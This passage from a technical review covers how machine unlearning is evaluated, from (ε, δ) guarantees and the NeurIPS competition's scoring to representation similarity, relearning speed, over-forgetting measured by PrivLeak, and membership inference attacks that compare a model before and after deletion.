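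Both inequalities are necessary. Imagine that retraining produces ten kinds of model equally often, while an unlearning method always produces the same one of the ten. The unlearned model is then at most ten times as likely as a retrained one to fall in any given set, so the lower inequality holds with ε = log 10, or about 2.3. The upper one fails for every ε unless δ is at least 0.9, because the method never produces the other nine kinds. (Mathematicians call the smallest δ that works for a given ε the hockey-stick divergence, and a developer can also fix ε in advance as an equivalence margin.)

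The definition also has a practical meaning. Suppose an observer receives a model and has to guess whether it is unlearned or retrained. Let α be the share of unlearned models that the observer mistakes for retrained ones, and β the share of retrained models mistaken for unlearned ones. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, adapt a theorem from differential privacy to show that

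α + e^ε β ≥ 1 − δ and β + e^ε α ≥ 1 − δ

If δ is zero and the observer makes both mistakes equally often, each error rate must be at least 1/(1 + e^ε). This minimum is 50% when ε is 0, which is no better than tossing a coin, about 27% when ε is 1, and about 5% when ε is 3. It holds for any test, including those not yet invented, however much computing power the observer has.

Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, give the observer a different task. The observer receives one unlearned model and some examples, and has to guess whether the examples come from the forget set or from an equally large set that was not used in training. The observer's advantage is the difference between how often it gives a particular answer in the two cases. Tu and colleagues average over every possible way of splitting the data, so each example is equally likely to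 be forgotten or unused. This removes the problem with German Credit, because an unusually easy example counts equally on both sides. They prove that no observer has any advantage against retraining, and that an (ε, δ) guarantee puts an upper limit on the advantage against any other method.

### Estimating ε at the NeurIPS competition

Without an (ε, δ) guarantee, researchers have to estimate ε from experiments. The largest attempt was a 2023 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which drew 1,121 teams. Triantafillou and colleagues organised it and trained a network to guess people's age groups from photographs of their faces. The forget set contained all the photographs of certain people, about 2% of the training data. The organisers ran each entry 512 times and trained 512 models without the forget set for comparison.

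They estimated ε separately for each forgotten photograph. Every model gives the correct age group some probability *p*, which the organisers converted to log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] to make the values closer to a bell curve. Each photograph then had 512 numbers from unlearned models and 512 from retrained ones. A simple attack picks a threshold and guesses that every model above it is unlearned, or that every model above it is retrained. Rearranging the two inequalities for the observer turns the attack's error rates into an estimate:

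ε = max{ log[(1 − δ − α)/β], log[(1 − δ − β)/α] }

Suppose an attack mistakes 10% of the unlearned models for retrained ones and 30% of the retrained models for unlearned ones. With a negligible δ, the two terms are log(0.9/0.3) = 1.1 and log(0.7/0.1) = 1.9, so the estimate is 1.9. The organisers tried many thresholds and kept the largest estimate. They also tried pairs of thresholds, because some methods produced models whose values clustered in the middle of the retrained models' range, where no single threshold separates the two groups.

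A photograph's points halved for every 0.5 increase in its ε. The entry's forgetting score was the average of these points over the forget set. To get the final score, the organisers multiplied this average by the unlearned models' accuracy on the retain set and on test data, each divided by the retrained models' accuracy on the same data.

The estimates are better for ranking methods than for certifying them. The attacks used one number per model and considered one photograph at a time, so a better attack might find a larger ε. Also, with 512 models in each group, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512, so no finite estimate can exceed about 6.2. However, choosing the best threshold on the same models used to test it exaggerates ε. When Triantafillou and colleagues tested the thresholds on fresh models, forgetting scores rose somewhat but the order of the methods did not change.

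The accuracy gap can miss differences on individual photographs, because they can cancel out in an average. The weakest method in the competition, which only continues training on the retain set, did badly by both measures. Its accuracy on the forget set was 93.6%, compared with 85.6% for the retrained models. But several of the other methods had very different forgetting scores even though their accuracy gaps were similar.

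Several entries beat the published methods, although the teams had used this same score to improve their entries. The entry with the best forgetting score reset the smallest 99% of the network's weights and then retrained on the retain set. It also received the largest penalty for reduced accuracy.

To save computation, the competition's organisers started all 512 runs of an entry from a single original model, a shortcut that Lanyon and colleagues later warned against. When the organisers repeated the analysis with many original models, they found that one leading entry had been scored too low because of the shortcut, but the rest of the ranking stayed the same. Their most rigorous version requires 20 separate experiments with 1,024 models of each kind, or 20,480 retrained models. Resampling from a pool of 8,192 gave similar results. The organisers acknowledge that an evaluation that takes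 far more computation than retraining defeats the purpose of approximate unlearning, unless a method that passes once can be relied on for other forget sets.

### KLoM and smaller samples

In 2024 Georgiev and colleagues proposed a related measure called KLoM, the KL divergence of margins. A classifier's margin on an example is how strongly it favours the correct label over the others. For each example, KLoM is the KL divergence between the distribution of margins across many unlearned models and the distribution across many retrained models. It is zero when the two distributions match exactly. KLoM allows for retraining variability because it compares the results of many training runs, whereas the earlier use of KL divergence compared two models' probabilities for different labels.

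*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) computed KLoM from 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models on the forget set, retained data and validation data. It concluded that gradient ascent is unsuitable for reliable unlearning, even though some runs appeared to unlearn ten random examples without breaking the model.

KLoM is an average over training runs, while ε depends on the worst case, so KLoM can be low when ε is high. Suppose a particular margin on some photograph appears in 1% of unlearning runs but only 0.01% of retraining runs. The KL divergence is then about 0.04, which looks negligible, but with δ at zero, ε is at least log 100, or about 4.6. An observer who sees that margin can be 99% sure that the model was unlearned rather than retrained, if both kinds are equally common to begin with. Setting δ to 0.01 allows for the whole difference and reduces ε to zero, so a low ε can only be interpreted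 together with its δ.

Later researchers have used fewer models. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) tests a training technique that favors parameters where small changes hardly affect the error. The researchers trained ten original models and 30 retrained models for each forget set, and estimated KLoM with ten bins. The technique often halved the divergence on the retain set but did not improve it on the forget set. Histograms this sparse are noisy, and KL divergence becomes infinite when an unlearned model falls in a bin that contains no retrained ones, so the results depend partly on how the researcher handles empty bins. Averaging over many examples still makes it possible to compare two techniques, but samples this small give little information about any single forgotten record.

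### Inside the network

Two models can give the same outputs for different reasons, so some researchers also compare their internals. Early papers measured the distance between the models' parameters. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that this distance is hard to interpret because swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, changes the list of parameters but not what the network computes.

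A better option is to compare how the networks respond to the same inputs. The layer just before the output turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the output layer computes a score for each label from that list. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove that identical outputs do not guarantee identical representations. Let *h* be a picture's representation in a retrained model and *W* the matrix that turns it into scores. If the output layer ignores some direction *z*, meaning that *Wz* = 0, then

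*W*(*h* + *z*) = *Wh*

Adding *z* to the representation of every forgotten picture therefore leaves every output unchanged. For example, if an output layer uses only the first of two numbers, (3, 0) and (3, 5) give the same score, but anyone who can see the representations can tell them apart. Yong and colleagues describe the theorem as modest because it shows only that outputs can match while representations differ.

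To find out whether it happens, they removed one class, airplanes, from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They compared representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ × ‖YYᵀ‖)

The matrix X holds one model's representations, with a row for each picture, and Y holds the other model's. XXᵀ and YYᵀ then contain each model's similarity for every pair of pictures, and centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely these two sets of similarities match. CKA is at most 1, and reordering a model's neurons doesn't change it.

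Yong and colleagues trained eleven models without airplanes and held one out as a check. They also tried a linear probe, which freezes the network, fits a new output layer to the original labels, including airplanes, and measures how well that layer recognises airplanes. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Accuracy on airplanes | Accuracy on other classes | CKA with retrained models, airplanes | Probe accuracy on airplanes |
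|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 0% | 98.7% | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 0.627 | 83.4% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.087 | 74.7% |

A retrained model never predicts "airplane", so the correct accuracy here is 0%, which all four unlearning methods match exactly. However, their representations differ from those of the retrained models. SCRUB trains a copy of the original model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set. The resulting model's similarity to the retrained models is 0.517, well below the held-out model's 0.800 and lower even than the original model's similarity before any unlearning.

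Among the ten retrained models, CKA on airplanes ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84. To allow for this variability, Yong and colleagues resampled the ten models 10,000 times, recalculated the range each time and counted how often a tested model's score fell outside it. They report a mismatch if this happens at least 95% of the time, no mismatch if it happens at most 5% of the time, and an inconclusive result otherwise. They repeated this for six measures of representation. The held-out retrained model showed no mismatch on five and was inconclusive on the sixth. Six of the seven unlearning methods they tested showed a mismatch on every measure. The seventh, POUR-P, which works on the representations directly, showed a mismatch on four and was inconclusive on two.

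POUR-P does better than SCRUB on CKA but much worse on the linear probe. SCRUB scores 46.0% on the probe, almost the same as the retrained model's 45.1%, so by this measure it has unlearned airplanes very well. The results can differ because CKA compares the overall arrangement of the airplane pictures, while the probe tests whether a simple classifier can separate airplanes from everything else. The choice of layer also matters. In the first three of the four blocks of layers that Yong and colleagues compared, even the original model had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one. Their tests cover only the removal of whole classes from image classifiers. Retraining the ten models took less than one hour on a single graphics processor, which would not be possible with a large language model.

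### A smaller signal in RULER

CKA gives one number for a whole set of pictures, which is of little use to a person who wants a single record removed. Cosma and Finke designed a measure that starts from individual records. For each record *x*, they compute the cosine similarity between its representation in the unlearned model and its representation in the retrained model. This is 1 if the two point in the same direction. Their main score is

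M₂ = mean similarity over the forget set − median similarity over the retain set

A score of zero means that the two models agree as much on forgotten records as on retained ones. A negative score means that they agree less on the forgotten records, which Cosma and Finke interpret as leftover memorisation.

They tested four unlearning methods on ten datasets of tabular records, such as incomes and medical measurements, removing 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data. All four methods passed the usual membership inference test on average, but M₂ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and fraction, and significantly so in ten. They then applied the score to pairs of retrained models, where no unlearning had taken place. Ten retrained models per dataset give 45 pairs, or 450 across all datasets, and the scores for these pairs were centred near zero. This suggests that the score's definition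 does not by itself make it negative.

Cosma and Finke start the original and retrained models from the same random seed because cosine similarity changes if a network's representations rotate. The 45 pairs in the check are models with different seeds, so the check is useful but doesn't show how much M₂ varies under the conditions of the main experiment.

The effect is also small and fragile. The values of M₂ lie between about −0.001 and −0.005. Replacing the retain set's median with its mean leaves only three of the 12 results significant and changes the sign of five. The main experiments processed the whole dataset at every training step. With ordinary small batches, the sign reversed for three of the four methods. Cosma and Finke report these limitations and say they have not demonstrated an exploitable risk for a classifier whose users see only its outputs. *RULER* is therefore much weaker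 evidence of leftover information than the CIFAR-10 results.

Cosma and Finke also propose a score that needs no retrained model. For each forgotten record, it finds the most similar retained record and ranks that similarity against the similarities among retained records. A forgotten record that is about as similar to the retained records as they are to each other should have a rank of about 0.50. On some datasets, however, retrained models also have ranks above 0.50. The average for unlearned models on the Breast Cancer dataset is about 0.60, and Cosma and Finke attribute such deviations to the shape of the data. As with membership inference, unlearned models should therefore be compared with the retrained models' score rather than a fixed target.

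### Should representations count if the outputs match?

There are good reasons to ignore representations. Most people who use a model see only its outputs, and if those match a retrained model's on every question they might ask, they can learn no more about the forget set than they could from the retrained model. The theorem's extra direction *z* does not affect the model's answers to any training example. Triantafillou and colleagues based their competition on outputs partly because comparing millions of parameters is impractical, and they note earlier evidence that access to a model's internals does not always make membership inference more successful. A difference in representations may also be harmless. The Amnesiac model's airplane representations are very unlike those of retrained models (CKA of 0.087), but they do not necessarily contain more information about airplanes.

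Yong and colleagues reply that many people do have access to a model's internals. Developers release models with open weights, and an auditor checking a deletion may be able to inspect the parameters. Cosma and Finke add that some services provide representations directly, for use in search or as input to other models. Someone who fits a new output layer to SSD's frozen network can recognise 70% of airplanes, compared with 45% using a retrained network. That person has gained information from the deleted pictures, even though the model itself never outputs "airplane".

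The (ε, δ) definition mostly settles the disagreement, because it can apply to whatever the observer receives. If the observer receives the parameters, the distributions of parameters have to match, and so do the distributions of representations computed from them. If the observer receives only outputs, only the outputs have to match. A developer who releases open weights therefore has to consider representations, while one who offers only a chat service usually does not. The chat service's outputs still have to match on everything the observer might ask, and a test that covers only the forget set in its original wording checks much less than that.

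### Speed of relearning

If a difference in representations matters, it should have some practical effect. One way to test for this is to train the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set and measure how quickly it recovers the rest. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto used relearning time as a measure in 2020. A retrained model can learn the forget set too, so the useful measurement is how much faster the unlearned model learns it.

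Yong and colleagues trained each model on five of the forgotten pictures and counted the passes it needed to recognise 90% of the test pictures from the same class.

| Model | Runs that recovered | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
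| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D, a variant of POUR-P, recovered sooner than any retrained model and kept more of their accuracy on other classes. This is good evidence that they retained some information about airplanes after unlearning, although three runs of each method is a small sample. SCRUB recovered fastest, but its accuracy on the other classes fell to zero. A model that labelled every picture "airplane" would produce the same figures, so SCRUB's speed is weak evidence of what it had kept. The Amnesiac models never recovered, although the probe could recognise 75% of airplanes from their representations. Relearning therefore fails to detect some of the remaining information, at least with five pictures and a limited number of passes. Its result depends on the data, learning rate and stopping point, which have to be the same for the retrained models.

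Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, make a similar comparison for language models. They measure how much a model's score on the forget set rises after training on that set, and calculate

r = (rise for the model trained only on the retain set) / (rise for the unlearned model)

If the retain-only model's score rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and the unlearned model's from 0.30 to 0.70, then *r* is 0.5, because the unlearned model regained twice as much. Dorna and colleagues treat any value above 1 as 1, so a model that relearns more slowly than the retain-only model receives the maximum value. This cap is reasonable if the only concern is leftover knowledge, but a model that relearns more slowly also differs from a retrained one.

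### Testing the measures themselves

Dorna and colleagues use this ratio to judge metrics rather than unlearning methods. They took about 400 unlearned language models and, for each metric, kept the useful ones that scored as having forgotten the data. If many of these then relearned it faster than the retain-only model, the metric had failed to detect remaining knowledge. They also compressed the models by storing each parameter in four bits. This adds no information, so any forgotten answers that reappear must still have been in the model.

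Before that, they checked whether each metric could detect knowledge at all. They trained 30 models on facts about some of TOFU's invented authors, presented in various ways, including biographies and paraphrased questions. Another 30 models trained on similar material without those facts. The test is how often a metric gives a higher score to a random model from the informed group than to one from the other group, a figure known as the AUC. A perfect metric has an AUC of 1, and a useless one 0.5. These are the results for five of the 12 metrics:

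| Metric | AUC | Robustness to compression | Robustness to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Membership inference from loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength, which did best overall, measures how little of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest word for word. A model that can finish a 20-word answer from the first five words scores 0.75. The truth ratio, which measures how much more likely a model is to produce a true answer than a similar false one, was the best at detecting knowledge but missed much of what relearning brought back. Membership inference was nearly as good at detection but unreliable after compression. The tests used a single benchmark and a model with one billion parameters,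 so the ranking may not hold for other benchmarks or models.

A high AUC also shows only that a metric can distinguish models that have the knowledge from models that don't, not how far a model is from a retrained one. When Dorna and colleagues ranked unlearning methods, part of their score combined four of these metrics and rose as a model appeared to know less. The model trained only on the retain set scored 0.31 on this part, while GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with continued training on the retain set, scored 0.97. A researcher can turn any of these metrics into a measure of distance by subtracting the retain-only model's value, and by that measure GradDiff is far from the retrained model.

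## Over-forgetting and how it is detected

GradDiff is far from the retrained model because it over-forgets, leaving a language model worse on the forget set than a model that never saw those examples. This can work against someone who wanted their data gone, because unnaturally poor performance on certain examples can reveal that they were once in the training data.

### How a method overshoots

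Many unlearning methods for language models adjust the parameters to minimise

−γL(forget) + αL(retain)

where L(forget) and L(retain) are the model's losses on the two sets, and γ and α are weights. As Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, point out, the first term rewards a higher loss on the forget set without giving a level at which to stop. A retrained model has some particular loss on the forget set, but the formula doesn't contain it.

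Suppose the original model gives a word in a forgotten sentence a probability *p* of 0.9, and a retrained model would give it 0.1. Language models compute a score for every possible word and convert the scores into probabilities. A step of gradient ascent lowers the forgotten word's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. This factor is 0.1 at first and 0.9 once the probability has fallen to 0.1, so the method is lowering the score nine times as fast when it passes the retrained model's level. If training continues until the probability is 0.001, the word's loss is 6.9, compared with 2.3 for the retrained model.

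The retain term limits this only indirectly, by penalising worse performance on the retain set. Training may settle where the two terms balance, but that point depends on γ and α and will match the retrained model only by chance.

NPO, one of the gentler variants of gradient ascent, has a brake. It multiplies each step by

2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β)

where *r* is the text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and β is usually 0.1. The multiplier starts at 1. Once a passage has become about 500 million times less likely (one factor of e for each word of a 20-word answer), it is down to 0.24. But the brake depends on the distance from the original model, not the distance to the retrained one. It slows the method without telling anyone where to stop.

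The overshoot matters because membership inference relies on differences in loss. Suppose a model's loss on ordinary unseen news articles is between 2 and 3. An article with a loss of 0.1 was probably in the training data. An article with a loss of 7 stands out just as much, most likely because someone deliberately raised its loss, which they would do only if the model had trained on it. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a hospital removes a patient's records from a model that diagnoses a disease. Anyone who discovers that the model was once trained on those records can infer that the patient has the disease.

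Researchers sometimes call this the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her home led hundreds of thousands of people to look at the photograph. An early remedy was the rewinding step added to the SCRUB method in 2023, which Luong and Chen explain keeps the method from forgetting more than retraining would. SCRUB saves copies of the model as it works, then returns to the one whose error on the forget set is closest to its error on similar unseen data.

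### Why a very low attack score is bad news

Researchers often summarise a membership inference attack by its AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Here, the AUC is how often a random forgotten example has a lower loss than a random unseen one.

Suppose an unlearned model has losses of 2.1, 2.3, 3.5, 4.0 and 5.0 on five forgotten articles, and 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6 on five unseen ones. The forgotten article has the lower loss in only five of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.2. An attacker who picks the article with the higher loss as the forgotten one is right in the other 20 pairs, so an AUC of 0.2 separates the two groups as well as 0.8 does. The attacker has to know which way to guess, but could find out by running the same unlearning method on a model of their own. Anyone who treats a lower AUC as better would still prefer this model to one that scores 0.5.

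A score of 0.5 is the right target only if the two groups are equally hard for a model that trained on neither. This was not true of the loan applicants in *RULER*. If a retrained model scores 0.6, an unlearned model that scores 0.5 is over-forgetting.

MUSE's measure of privacy leakage therefore takes the retrained model's AUC as its baseline:

PrivLeak = [AUC(unlearned) − AUC(retrained)] / AUC(retrained)

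Lee and colleagues count the pairs the other way round, so their AUC is high when the forgotten examples look *less* familiar than unseen ones. The original model was trained on the forgotten examples, so its AUC is near 0 and its PrivLeak is near −100%. A large negative PrivLeak means under-forgetting and a large positive one means over-forgetting. Lee and colleagues accept values between −5% and 5%.

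On news articles their retrained model had an AUC of 0.47, which makes it possible to work out approximate AUCs for the others:

| Model | Verbatim copying | Questions on the forget set | PrivLeak | AUC (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 0.00 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 0.47 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | +5.2% | 0.49 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 4.9 | 31.0 | +108.1% | 0.98 |
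| NPO with retain-set training | 1.2 | 54.6 | +105.8% | 0.97 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | +109.6% | 0.99 |

Gradient ascent with retain-set training nearly matches the retrained model on questions about the articles, yet an attacker who compares one forgotten article with one unseen article can tell which is which about 98% of the time. Who's Harry Potter, a method that subtracts the effect of extra training on the forget set from the model's predictions, almost matches the retrained model on verbatim copying and is even easier to attack. (The published table labels its result "under-unlearn", but by the formula it is the most extreme over-forgetting on the news articles.)

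NPO with retain-set training both under-forgets and over-forgets. The unlearned model answers questions about the articles much better than the retrained model does, so it has kept too much of their content. But it also finds their exact wording so unlikely that the articles stand out. An auditor who found the excess knowledge and strengthened the unlearning would make the articles stand out even more.

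Plain gradient ascent has almost no privacy leakage, because it damaged the model so badly that forgotten and unseen articles look alike. PrivLeak is therefore informative only alongside a check that the model still works. Its scale is also uneven. The lowest possible value is −100%, but the highest depends on the retrained model's AUC. The maximum is about +113% here and would be only +25% if that AUC were 0.8. A score of +20% would be a mild overshoot in the first case and nearly the worst possible result in the second.

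### What happens as training continues

The usual objectives have no stopping point, so the length and strength of training determine how much a model forgets. Luong and Chen tracked this on TOFU, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a forget set of 5% of the invented authors. They trained for 20 passes over the data instead of the usual ten, and measured privacy leakage and distance to the retrained model throughout. The distance is the average gap between the two models on four measures of how well a model knows the forget set.

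NPO and WGA, a weighted form of gradient ascent, both overshot the retrained model within the first ten passes. NPO then settled at a privacy leakage of +24%, but WGA kept rising to +52%, where it was three times as far from the retrained model as at its closest. UNDIAL, which lowers the score of each forgotten word by a fixed amount, never got above −84%.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, has the same effect. These are the privacy leakage figures after the usual ten passes. RMU, introduced in the WMDP paper, pushes a model's internal representations of the forget set towards a random direction. Luong and Chen's own method, SHIFT, trains on a slightly different schedule.

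| Learning rate | NPO | RMU | SHIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | −100% | −98% | −97% |
| 0.00001 | −70% | −41% | −74% |
| 0.00002 | +8% | +50% | −23% |
| 0.00003 | +37% | +50% | +6% |
| 0.00005 | +52% | +46% | +6% |

NPO comes close to the retrained model at one of the five settings, but a researcher without a retrained model for comparison would not know which. Worse, the usual way of choosing a setting favors over-forgetting. Luong and Chen calculated a common overall score that combines forgetting with general ability. The retrained model scores 0.641, while WGA scores 0.692 at its highest learning rate, where its privacy leakage is +54%. A researcher tuning NPO for this score would pick the setting with a leakage of +37% over the one with +8%.

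SHIFT tries to supply the missing target. It moves the fine-tuned model part of the way back towards its parameters before fine-tuning, then briefly trains it on the retain set. Suppose fine-tuning moved the model 8 units in directions that the retain set supports and 4 units in directions that only the forget set supports. Going halfway back leaves 4 and 2. Training on the retain set restores the first number to 8 but leaves the second at 2, so the model is now at (8, 2), halfway between where it started, (8, 4), and the retrained model at (8, 0). SHIFT doubles the resulting change in the model's predictions to estimate the retrained model's predictions, trains the model to match that estimate on the forget set, and repeats. Once the model reaches (8, 0), moving it back and training it on the retain set returns it to the same point, so the process stops by itself.

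Luong and Chen prove this for a simplified model in which outputs change linearly with the parameters. In a real language model, the estimate recovered about 80% of the true drop in the log probability of forgotten words. SHIFT stayed close to the retrained model when they ran it for twice its normal length, while NPO and WGA drifted away.

The comparison somewhat favors SHIFT, since Luong and Chen chose its training budget on this same model and forget set, and ran each competitor only once. SHIFT did much worse on MUSE's news articles, where it scored 57.2 on questions about the forget set, while the retrained model scored 32.8. It also needs a copy of the model from before it was trained on the forget set, which may not exist for pretraining data. The case against objectives with no target doesn't depend on SHIFT's performance, though, because five of the six older methods in the learning-rate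 test overshot at the highest learning rate.

Over-forgetting doesn't even guarantee that the knowledge is gone. Luong and Chen took models unlearned at the middle learning rate, trained them again on half of the forgotten authors, and tested them on the other half. Before this extra training, RMU's extraction strength (how easily a model completes the forgotten answers word for word) was 0.029, below the retrained model's 0.060. Afterwards it was 0.195, while the retrained model's had risen only to 0.070. RMU had made the answers harder to extract than if the model had never learned them, but much of the information was still there.

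### Telling unlearned models from retrained ones

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison into a contest modelled on those in cryptography. An observer chooses the training data and the forget set, and receives the original model. The observer then receives an unlearned model and a retrained one in random order and must tell which is which. A method passes only if no efficient observer can do better than chance by more than a negligible amount.

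They tested four methods on CIFAR-10 image classifiers, with 128 trials for each size of forget set. Two of them, SSD and amnesiac unlearning, appeared in the previous section's experiments. "Bad teacher" unlearning trains the model to treat forgotten images as an untrained network would, and certified deep unlearning adds random noise and has an (ε, δ) guarantee. The observers identified the unlearned model more than 60% of the time at every size, and every time when the forget set was a whole class.

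One observer used membership inference scores. By this measure, the three methods without a guarantee usually made the forgotten images look less like training data than retraining did. SSD was an exception when it had to forget more than 30 images. Many such methods are designed to minimize this score, but Brimhall and colleagues argue that they should aim to match the retrained model's score.

The other observer measured the KL divergence between each candidate and the original model on forgotten images with added noise. Unlearned models were much closer to the original than retrained models were. With a forget set of 1,000 images, this observer distinguished models produced by certified deep unlearning from retrained ones in every trial, at every noise level tested.

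This second result is weaker evidence of leftover information than it appears. An unlearned model starts from the original's parameters and may keep many accidental features of that training run, while the retrained model starts from new random values. The observer can detect the unlearned model's similarity to the original even if nothing from the forget set remains. Brimhall and colleagues prove that if training is random but the unlearning method is not, the method can never pass the contest, however well it removes the data, because the observer can run the method on the original model and see which candidate matches. The contest suits a developer who promises that nobody will be able to tell that a deletion took place, but it is too strict for one who promises only to remove the data's influence. Brimhall and colleagues also show that enough differential privacy to satisfy their definition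 would leave a model no more useful than an untrained one.

When a developer removes a whole class, the model's probabilities for the remaining classes can reveal the deletion. Given a picture of a cat, a classifier that never learned about cats might assign most of the probability to "dog". A method that only lowers the probability of "cat" to zero may distribute the rest differently. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) introduces a membership inference attack that uses the probability of the most similar remaining class, and finds that existing methods are vulnerable to it. The proposed remedy uses similarities between classes to estimate how a retrained model would distribute the probability, then trains the unlearned model to do the same. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the gap to retrained models on the new attack by 46% compared with the best earlier method.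 *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* likewise finds that many class-unlearning methods pass the standard tests but leave subtle traces of the deleted class.

Unlearning can leave detectable traces in a language model even when the questions have nothing to do with the forget set. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a simple classifier to distinguish original models from versions unlearned with RMU or NPO. It was over 90% accurate on unrelated prompts, and larger models were easier to detect. Paper Notes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, an online summary of the study, gives results for individual models. The forget set was weapons-related knowledge from WMDP, and the unrelated prompts came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. From the answers' text alone, the classifier identified RMU in 96% of cases for the 34-billion-parameter Yi model and 79% for an 8B Llama,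 but only 54% for the 7B Zephyr, which is close to guessing. For NPO, the figure for Zephyr was 99–100%. When the classifier had access to the model's internal activations, its accuracy for RMU was generally above 90%.

When the classifier was trained only on answers to WMDP questions, its accuracy on the 8B Llama's answers to MMLU questions fell from 79% to 52%. An attacker therefore needs answers from both original and unlearned models to both kinds of question.

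These accuracies don't measure over-forgetting directly, because Chen, Pal and colleagues compared unlearned models with the originals, not with retrained ones. Any further training might leave a recognisable mark, and a retrained model might also be easy to tell from the original. But the study shows that a developer can't count on a deletion going unnoticed. According to Paper Notes, an attacker who knows that a model has undergone unlearning can use statistics of its outputs to identify forgotten data with more than 70% accuracy.

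Attackers can do better with access to the model's parameters. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues identified members of the forget set with up to 99% accuracy in tests on 258 unlearned models and four methods. Mou reports in an account of the same project that the best attacks used gradients, which require the parameters, and that attacks based only on loss barely beat guessing. In MUSE, by contrast, an attack based on loss was enough. How easily over-forgetting can be detected without the parameters evidently depends on the unlearning method and how aggressively the developer applies it.

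### Damage to similar examples

Over-forgetting can also affect examples outside the deletion request. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compared unlearned and retrained models one example at a time. When they removed the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits, using either gradient ascent or random labels, the digits whose representations were closest to those of the nines lost the most accuracy relative to retraining.

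The reason is easiest to see in linear regression, where a model predicts by multiplying an example's features by its parameters and adding up the results. Gradient ascent on one deleted example, *f*, can only move the parameters in the direction of that example's features. The prediction for another example, *q*, then changes in proportion to the overlap between the two, ⟨*q*, *f*⟩. Dolgova and Stich prove that, compared with retraining, the expected squared error on a retained example rises by

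⟨*q*, *f*⟩² × *c*σ²

plus a remainder that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here σ² is the amount of noise in the data, and *c* depends on the deleted example and the number and size of the steps, but not on *q*. If all feature lists have length one, an example with a similarity of 0.9 to the deleted one suffers nine times as much extra error as an example with a similarity of 0.3 (0.81 against 0.09).

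An average can easily hide this damage. If 2% of test images are close to the forget set and accuracy on them falls by 20 points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, which could pass for retraining variability. The damage should be measured against a retrained model rather than the original, because retraining can also make a model worse on neighbouring examples by removing relevant data, and that part of the decline is legitimate.

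In Dolgova and Stich's analysis of random labels, continuing to train on the retain set can restore correct predictions for the retained examples without restoring them for new inputs that resemble the forgotten ones. Suppose a hospital unlearns the records of several patients with a rare condition. The model might still be correct about everyone left in its training data but do worse than a retrained model on the next patient with similar symptoms. An auditor would notice this only by testing unseen cases similar to those in the forget set.

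Dolgova and Stich trace the problem to the training targets that the method uses for the forget set. A random label conflicts with what the surrounding data implies, and the conflict spreads through the shared parameters. They instead train a small network on the retained examples nearest to the forget set and use its predictions as the new targets. In tests that removed part of a class from CIFAR-100, this brought the unlearned model substantially closer to the retrained one, especially near the forget set.

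### Comparing the model before and after

If a method has no under-forgetting or over-forgetting, the unlearned model by itself leaks nothing about the deleted data. However, someone who also has the original model can learn about that data by comparing the two. Suppose a company publishes its total payroll, which is £500,000 in May and £460,000 in June, after one employee has left. The June total is exactly what it would be if that person had never worked there, so it reveals nothing about them by itself. But anyone who kept the May figure can work out that the employee earned £40,000.

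Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, showed that the same thing happens with machine learning, even when the developer deletes an example by retraining from scratch. Their attacker can only query the model, but has saved its outputs from before the deletion. To learn what a deletion looks like, the attacker trains similar models on other data, deletes examples from that data one at a time and retrains. The attacker then trains a classifier to tell, from a pair of outputs, whether an example was in the first model's training data but not the second's.

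These are some of the results, given as AUCs, alongside those of an ordinary membership inference attack that uses only the original model. Adult is a dataset about people's incomes, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Data and model | Original model only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.505 | 0.600 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.630 | 0.881 |
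| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
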